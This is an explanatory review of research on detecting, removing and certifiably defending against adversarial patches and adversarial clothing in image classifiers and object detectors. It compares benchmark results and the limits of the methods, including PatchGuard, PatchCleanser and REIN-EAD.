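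The result of an adaptive test also depends on how strong the attack is. Segment and Complete contains several yes-or-no thresholds that block gradient calculations. Liu and colleagues tried different ways around them and reported the most damaging one they found. It lowered the defense's mAP by only 1 point, which could mean that the defense is strong or that a stronger attack had not yet been found.

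### Eight photographs

To test on printed patches, the team needed to know exactly which pixels of each APRICOT photograph belonged to the patch, but MITRE had supplied only bounding boxes. Three annotators traced the outlines, and Liu and colleagues released the result as APRICOT-Mask. They trained a larger segmenter on photographs of 54 patches and tested it on 138 photographs of the other six.

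The defense reduced the targeted success rate from 7.97 to 2.17 percent, or from 11 photographs to 3. That is encouraging, but the difference is only eight photographs. MITRE had not designed the patches to attack this detector, so most of them failed even without a defense. The test was also not adaptive, because the set of photographs was fixed. Adversarial training did slightly worse than no defense in this test.

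### More kinds of patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 defenses under common conditions. Its dataset contains 94,000 images with 94 types of patches, made with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors. The main tests used patches that hide people and measured average precision for the class "person" at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Without a defense, this score averaged 30.7 percent across the 11 detectors. Segment and Complete raised the average to 60.9 percent.

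Three newer methods did better. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions that don't look like normal image content, reached 76.5 percent. PAD, which looks for regions that differ from their surroundings and outlines them with a large segmentation model, reached 76.1 percent. NAPGuard, a detector trained to find patches, reached 75.9 percent. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car, while Segment and Complete took 44 milliseconds and NutNet took 71.

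Patches designed to look natural, such as pictures of dogs, were harder to find. Against one such attack, GNAP, average precision was 73.5 percent with or without Segment and Complete, whose masks barely overlapped the patches. Although natural-looking patches did much less damage to undefended detectors than the others did, the results suggest that a segmenter learns what its training patches look like and may miss patches that look different.

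If that's the problem, more varied training should help, and it did when the researchers retrained Segment and Complete on their own dataset. Its average precision on AdvCloak, a type of patch left out of the training, rose from 4.2 to 71.3 percent. Another defense, Ad-YOLO, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 percent on the same patches, so varied training data is not enough by itself.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) studies a simpler version of the problem, in which the program only has to decide whether an image contains a patch. Kumar and Agarwal pasted ten published patches onto images from ImageNet and COCO, extracted features with either VGG16 or a vision transformer, and passed the features to conventional classifiers. When the training and test images contained the same patch, one of these classifiers reached at least 99 percent accuracy on COCO for all ten patches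 with VGG16 features, and 86 to 95 percent with the transformer's. The transformer generalized better to patches absent from the training images, so anyone who chose between the two by testing only familiar patches would have picked the wrong one.

Kumar and Agarwal also added the kind of noise that cameras produce to the images. With the most harmful kind of noise, ResNet-50's accuracy on patched images fell from 60.9 percent to 12.5 percent. Noise lowers accuracy even without a patch, so an interaction between the two can't account for the whole drop. Still, tests on clean digital images probably understate how dangerous patches are.

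The 2025 benchmark also included adaptive attacks, which easily bypassed Segment and Complete. PAD withstood them. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of its segmentation model, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate useful gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* warns that a defense can look robust because the test attack cannot find a good direction, so PAD's result is weak evidence of security. In a later comparison on images of 3D objects, an adaptive attack succeeded against PAD 90 percent of the time. The task was different, but the result makes it hard to treat PAD as resistant in general.

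PAD also had trouble with printed patches. When the benchmark team photographed 30 types with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels, PAD fell behind many methods it had beaten in digital tests. It often found the patch, but it also mistook people for patches and removed them from the image.

### Large clothes and small pedestrians

Segment and Complete assumes a patch of limited size. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested defenses against larger patches, starting with Feature Norm Clipping, which caps unusually large values inside the detector. It worked against patches of the usual size, but the benefit vanished when they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and adapted it to the defense.

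A person carrying a huge board would attract attention, so the team printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers. They optimized it jointly against three versions of Faster R-CNN: one undefended, one with Feature Norm Clipping, and one adversarially trained. Two actors wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack counted as successful if the detector drew no box around the person that was both confident and accurate enough.

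The clothes succeeded in 96.1 percent of frames without a defense, and in 64.8 to 98.4 percent with one, depending on which of nine defenses was used. With Segment and Complete or NAPGuard, the rate was exactly the same as with no defense for all four sets of clothes that the team made, so these two defenses apparently did nothing. In digital tests, however, Segment and Complete cut the average precision for people wearing harmless random textures from 88.5 to 48.5 percent, probably by blacking out their clothes.

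Even a perfect segmenter would help little here, because removing the shirt and trousers removes most of the person. Adversarial training avoids this problem and had the best result against the jointly optimized clothes, at 64.8 percent. It reduced the success of clothes designed for an undefended detector to 5.5 percent, but clothes designed against it succeeded 76.6 percent of the time. The physical tests used only two people and one type of detector, so the exact ranking of the defenses may not hold elsewhere.

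Small patches are also a problem for these defenses. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, tested PAD and NAPGuard on high-resolution images from driving datasets, where pedestrians fill less of the picture. They counted an attack as successful only if at least one person in the image had no overlapping detection box. They set this demanding standard for the attacker because a car would probably still brake for a badly drawn box.

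| Dataset | Attack success without PAD (%) | Attack success with PAD (%) | NAPGuard's average precision in finding patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA (ordinary photographs) | 23.3 | 18.0 | 99.5 |
| KITTI | 38.4 | 50.7 | 58.2 |
| BDD100K | 60.0 | 57.3 | 50.9 |
| nuImages | 54.4 | 48.1 | 42.9 |
| A2D2 | 43.1 | 48.4 | 49.7 |

PAD made the attack more successful on two of the four driving datasets. Cao and colleagues found that it often missed the patch, or most of it, and sometimes removed buildings behind the pedestrians instead. NAPGuard found almost every patch in the INRIA photographs, which it had been trained on, but was only about half as reliable on the driving images.

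The patches came from a method that Cao and colleagues had designed to work on unfamiliar detectors and high-resolution images. The method used no knowledge of PAD or NAPGuard, so these were not adaptive attacks. NAPGuard's figures measure how well it locates patches, and may not predict how many pedestrians a detector would recover once the patches were removed. In the 2025 benchmark, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet did more to restore detection despite locating them only moderately well.

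### Moving the camera

All these defenses use a single image. A robot or a car can get another view, and DARPA's plan for GARD's third phase included defenses that actively gather data. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such defense, called REIN-EAD. One network combines each new image with a running summary of the earlier ones and makes a prediction. Another network uses the summary to choose the next camera movement. The system learns by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for movements that make the prediction more accurate and less uncertain.

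REIN-EAD could have avoided a patch by turning the camera until the patch was out of view, so the team restricted the camera's range of angles. They also tested whether extra views alone were enough. In a face-recognition test, a system that moved at random and combined its views held most impersonation attacks to a success rate of 4 to 8 percent, but a patch optimized to work from many angles succeeded 77 percent of the time. REIN-EAD reduced that to 7 percent, so most of its protection against that patch came from how it chose and combined the views.

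Yang and colleagues attached patches to the sides of vehicles in the CARLA driving simulator. Without a defense, average precision (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) was 28 to 39 percent, depending on the attack. With REIN-EAD, it was 82 to 83 percent, about the same as without an attack. With Segment and Complete, it was 27 to 42 percent, partly because that defense's shape completion covered too much of the scene.

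Those four attacks targeted the object detector and were not adapted to the defense. Yang and colleagues did run adaptive attacks in the test on 3D objects where PAD did so badly. These succeeded 29 percent of the time against REIN-EAD, 57 percent against a version of Segment and Complete trained on adversarial patches, and 100 percent against JPEG compression or no defense. REIN-EAD was clearly the best of the group, but an attack that succeeds more than a quarter of the time is still usable.

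Additional views also take time, and a fixed surveillance camera can't get them. Robots suit this defense better, but many now run on models that process images and language together, like those attacked in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Yang and colleagues tested face recognition, object classification and vehicle detection, so it's unclear whether moving the camera would protect a robot following a spoken instruction while a patch is in view.

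## Defenses with a mathematical guarantee

To judge a defense that finds and removes patches, researchers attack it, so a good result holds only until someone builds a better attack. A certified defense comes with a proof that, for a particular image, no patch up to a stated size can change the model's correct answer, whatever the patch's position or pattern. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defense, and unlike Segment and Complete's, it doesn't depend on a segmenter finding the patch.

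Each image needs its own proof, and for many images the proof fails. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the defense labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. If this share is 60 percent, no patch within the size limit can push accuracy on the test set below 60 percent, though accuracy under the strongest attack may be higher.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, credit Chiang and colleagues with introducing the first certified defense against patches in 2020. In the paper that introduced it, Chiang and colleagues also broke Local Gradient Smoothing, cutting its accuracy on ImageNet to 14 percent. Their defense used interval bound propagation, which starts with the full range of values that patched pixels could take and tracks it through every layer of the network.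 On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, it certified 30.3 percent of images against a patch 5 pixels wide, but correctly labeled only 47.8 percent of clean images. They wrote that the defense was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

### Voting on narrow bands

Levine and Feizi, at the University of Maryland, developed a defense that classifies an image by combining many predictions. The classifier receives one narrow vertical band of the image, with everything else blanked out, and predicts a label. The defense repeats this for every position of the band, wrapping around at the edge, so an image 224 pixels wide produces 224 votes, and it outputs the label with the most votes.

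A patch can influence only the bands that touch it. Suppose the patch is 42 pixels wide and each band is 19 pixels wide. A band touches the patch if its left edge falls on one of the patch's 42 columns or on one of the 18 columns just before them, which makes 60 positions. In general, a patch *m* pixels wide touches at most *m* + *b* − 1 bands of width *b*. Switching one vote from the correct label to a rival narrows the lead by two, so 60 votes can erase a lead of at most 120. The correct label *c* is therefore safe if its vote count *n* satisfies

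$$n_c > \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'} + 2(m+b-1)$$

If two labels share all 224 votes, the winner needs at least 173 of them, or 77 percent. That share is hard to reach with a classifier that receives less than a tenth of the picture at a time.

An earlier method for attacks on scattered pixels estimated the vote from random samples. Levine and Feizi had few enough possible bands to count every vote, so they called their method "derandomized". Exact counting alone raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 7 percentage points, and their best version reached 57.6 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for Chiang and colleagues' method. On handwritten digits, Chiang and colleagues' method did better, with 60.4 percent to 52.4.

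The results on ImageNet were much weaker. Levine and Feizi used 25-pixel bands on images 299 pixels wide and certified 13.9 percent of 1,000 test images against a 42-pixel-wide patch covering about 2 percent of the image. Accuracy on clean images was 44.6 percent. Their acknowledgments list HR001119S0026, the number of DARPA's GARD solicitation, so the program apparently paid for part of the work.

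Much of the weakness came from the classifier. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) kept the voting rule but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can drop the blank parts of the image. Against a patch covering 2 percent of the pixels, a small transformer certified 31.6 percent of ImageNet images, compared with 18.3 percent for a ResNet-50 of similar size. A larger transformer reached 38.3 percent.

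### Removing the most suspicious window

Counting votes without considering their positions can fail to certify a correct prediction that the patch cannot change. Xiang and colleagues, at Princeton, give an example with a row of eleven votes in which every third one is wrong and the patch can reach three neighbors. The correct label leads by 8 to 3, but the voting rule requires a lead of more than 6. Any three neighbors include one vote that is already wrong, so the attacker can switch only two, and the correct label still wins by 6 to 5.

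Their defense, PatchGuard, makes use of the fact that a patch corrupts neighboring features. It relies on a network with small receptive fields, usually BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 in which each local feature depends on only 17 by 17 pixels. The width of the window of features that a patch can reach is

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

where *p* is the largest patch width the defense allows for, *r* is the width of the receptive field, and *s* is the distance in pixels between the centers of neighboring fields. The brackets mean rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch and BagNet's spacing of 8 pixels, *w* = 48/8 = 6. The patch can therefore corrupt at most 36 of the network's 676 features. In an ordinary ResNet-50, with fields 483 pixels wide and 32 pixels apart, the window would be 17 features wide, although the whole grid is only 7 wide.

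For each label, PatchGuard then sets negative values to zero, deletes the window with the most evidence for that label, and sums the rest. In the earlier example with 49 local scores, this removes the location where "toaster" scored 150, so the total for "toaster" falls to zero, while the total for "banana" falls only from 96 to 94.

The proof covers one possible patch position at a time. A wrong label has a fixed amount of evidence, *t*, outside the patch's window, and the attacker adds an amount *e* inside it. Because PatchGuard deletes the window with the most evidence, it removes at least *e*, which leaves the wrong label with no more than *t*. The attacker can also erase all the evidence for the correct label inside the patch's window, and PatchGuard then deletes the strongest remaining window. If the correct label still has more evidence than any wrong label's *t*, no patch at that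 position can succeed. PatchGuard certifies the image if this holds for every position.

On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2 percent of the pixels, PatchGuard certified 26.0 percent of images and correctly labeled 54.6 percent of clean images. Derandomized smoothing certified 14.0 percent and correctly labeled 44.4 percent of clean images. Training mattered as much as the masking rule. When Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet conventionally, certified accuracy was 13.3 percent, and it about doubled when they also deleted the strongest window during training. With ten easily distinguished classes instead of a thousand, PatchGuard certified 86.7 percent of images.

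Most of the accuracy lost on clean images was due to the small receptive fields. Without any defense, BagNet scores 56.5 percent on ImageNet, compared with 76.1 percent for ResNet-50. PatchGuard's acknowledgments list the Army, the Navy and the National Science Foundation among its funders, but not GARD.

### Two rounds of masking

A defense cannot certify more images than it labels correctly, so a more accurate classifier raises the limit on how many it can certify. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) works with any classifier, including the most accurate ones, because it masks the image itself. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

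PatchCleanser first applies each mask in a set to the image, one at a time, and records the classifier's label. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every mask in the set, in turn, as a second mask. If the label stays the same with every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it rejects the first mask. If it rejects all the masks that produced minority labels, it returns the majority label from the first round.

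The condition for a certificate is that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. PatchCleanser then cannot return a wrong label for any patched version:

- The first-round labels cannot all be wrong, because one mask covers the patch and restores the correct label.
- A wrong minority label cannot survive the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and the label changes.
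- If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that covers the patch leads PatchCleanser to accept it. With the patch gone, every second mask gives the correct label too.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labeled 83.9 percent of clean images correctly and certified 62.1 percent against a patch covering 2 percent of the pixels, 36 percentage points more than PatchGuard. The table compares the methods, using Salman and colleagues' figures for the first three.

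| Defense | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| PatchGuard | 55.1 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| Smoothing with a large transformer | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9 | | 62.1 | |

These results can be roughly compared with GARD's goals. Undefended classifiers of that period scored 80 to 90 percent on clean ImageNet images, and a patch can reduce that almost to zero. PatchCleanser's DFOM would then be at least 0.69 to 0.78, about the Phase 2 goal of 0.7 and well short of the Phase 3 goal of 0.95. No attack within the size limit could lower PatchCleanser's figure on the same images. Segment and Complete's 0.86 was higher, but it was measured on a different task, and a better attack could lower it.

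### The price in computation

A 32-pixel mask has more than 37,000 possible positions in a 224-pixel image, too many to test. PatchCleanser uses fewer, larger masks. If the mask moves in steps of *s* pixels, it has to be *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide to ensure that at least one position completely covers a patch of width *p*. With six positions along each side, the step is 33 pixels and the masks are 64 pixels wide. A clean image usually needs 36 runs of the classifier, but an image could need over a thousand if the predictions for its masked copies often disagree. With three positions along each side, nine runs are usually enough, but each mask is 96 pixels wide and hides 18 percent of the image, which makes mistakes more likely.

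Smoothing also requires a lot of computation. In Salman and colleagues' tests, derandomized smoothing took 149.5 seconds to process 1,024 images, compared with 0.67 seconds for an ordinary ResNet-50. The large transformer took 31.5 seconds with every band and 3.2 seconds with every tenth band. Skipping bands lowered its certified accuracy only from 38.3 to 36.9 percent. PatchGuard needs much less computation because BagNet computes all its local features in one pass. On the ten-class dataset, it took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.1 for BagNet alone.

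*PatchCURE* (2023) combines the two Princeton designs and lets the user choose how much accuracy to give up for speed. The first part of its network has small receptive fields and runs once, producing a grid of features. PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking then operate on this grid, so only the rest of the network runs again for each mask. Splitting the network at a later layer leaves less to repeat, but it restricts more of the network to small receptive fields, which lowers accuracy.

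### Alarms and images that already contain a patch

A weaker guarantee is that the system will raise an alarm whenever a patch causes a wrong label. One simple version makes copies of the image with a mask in each possible position, and raises an alarm if any copy gets a different label from the original. It can certify an image only if every masked copy of the clean image gets the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best defenses of this kind failed on one in four ImageNet images.

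Their method, HiCert, also raises an alarm if any masked copy gets the same label as the original with low confidence. It can therefore certify an image even if some masked copies get the wrong label, as long as the classifier's confidence in those labels is below a threshold. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, the mask that covers the patch produces the same copy as it would from the clean image. That copy gets either the correct label, which differs from the attacker's, or a wrong label with low confidence. Either result raises an alarm. With a patch covering 2 percent of an ImageNet image, HiCert narrowed the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1.

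That figure has to be read together with the number of false alarms, because at a threshold of 1 HiCert certifies every image but also raises an alarm on every image. Zhou and colleagues accept more warnings on clean images because they put safety first in the systems they have in mind. An attacker can still disrupt such a system by setting off alarms, which is a serious problem for a car with no driver to take over.

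PatchCleanser's certificates are also limited because researchers compute them on clean, labeled test images. A deployed camera delivers unlabeled images, some of which may already contain a patch. Comparing the masked copies with the model's own prediction removes the need for a true label, but this check fails when a patch has fooled the model, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the prediction. The images for which a certificate would be most useful therefore don't get one. Smoothing can certify patched images, but it lowers accuracy on clean ones.

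*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of masks to get around this. It first tries every pair of masks and treats the image as clean if the label never changes. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask with which no further pair of masks changes the label, and takes this as a sign that the mask has removed the only patch. In either case, the certificate requires the label to stay the same when one more mask is added.

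For patches 16 pixels wide on ImageNet, MRCert achieved 35.1 percent adversarial certified accuracy, which measures success on images that already contain a patch. PatchCURE failed completely on this test, and Zhou and colleagues prove that it must. But a 16-pixel patch covers only about 0.5 percent of a 224-pixel image, a quarter of the area covered in most of the results above. The certificate also guarantees only that the label matches the one the clean image would have received, which could be wrong.

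### Patches outside the guarantee

One advantage of certificates against physical attacks is that they cover every possible pattern, no matter how the attacker optimized the patch, which printer produced it or how the camera altered its colors.

The size limit fits physical attacks less well because it is a share of the image, while a poster has a fixed size in inches. Halving the distance to the camera quadruples the area the poster fills. An APRICOT patch that fills the typical 2 percent of a photograph from ten feet away would fill 3 percent from about eight feet. Rotating a patch is also a problem because the certificates cover squares aligned with the edges of the image, and a square turned by 45 degrees fits only inside an aligned square of twice its area. Attackers also have a reason to use larger patches, because Sharma and colleagues note that these work better on objects farther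 away.

If a patch is larger than the limit, the proof no longer applies, although the attack may still fail. Salman and colleagues point out that a PatchGuard model set for one patch size certifies nothing against larger ones. The defender can choose a larger limit in advance, which lowers certified accuracy only slightly when there are few classes. In PatchGuard's ten-class test, preparing for a patch covering 4.5 percent of the image when the actual patch covered 1 percent lowered certified accuracy from 89.0 to 86.0 percent. With a patch 96 pixels wide, about 18 percent of the image, certified accuracy was still 50.7 percent. On the full ImageNet, however, going from a 1 percent patch to a 3 percent patch reduced the number of certified images by more than a third.

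No defense can work if a patch can cover everything that distinguishes a photograph of a dog from one of a cat, because the attacker can then make the two images identical, and no classifier can label both correctly. Adversarial clothing comes close to covering that much, and it is a common form of attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven physical attacks on visible-light person detectors, and eight of them use adversarial clothing.

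Patches that aren't square are less of a problem. On ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 14.2 percent of images against a square patch 48 pixels wide, and between 11.7 and 15.3 percent against rectangles of about the same area. However, the defender has to know the patch's shape beforehand.

Several patches are harder to defend against than one. PatchGuard can treat them as one large patch, but if they are far apart, that region may cover most of the image. It can also delete the strongest features one by one, wherever they are, but then it certifies fewer images. According to Zhou and colleagues, extending PatchCleanser to two patches requires applying up to four masks at once. With 36 masks to choose from, the number of combinations to check rises from 666 to almost 67,000, and the classifier has to be right with up to a third of the image hidden. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticizes smoothing on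 similar grounds, since flaws in medical images may be irregular or spread over several regions.

The proofs also assume that the image outside the patch stays exactly the same. A real poster can cast a shadow or change the camera's exposure, which alters pixels elsewhere. When Levine and Feizi attacked their smoothed classifier with small changes spread over the whole image, it was somewhat less accurate than an undefended one.

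Almost all these certificates are for classifiers that give each image one label. PatchDEMUX (2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that list everything in a picture, but a car also needs the objects' locations. DetectorGuard (2021) and ObjectSeeker provide certificates for object detectors, but only against hiding attacks. Masking suits these attacks because at least one masked copy of the image is free of the patch, and the detector can find a pedestrian in that copy if the mask leaves enough of the person visible. A system that keeps every object found in any copy will then keep the pedestrian. But it will also keep any false objects that the patch creates in the other copies. All 60 of APRICOT's patches were designed to create false objects, so a certificate against hiding attacks would not cover them.
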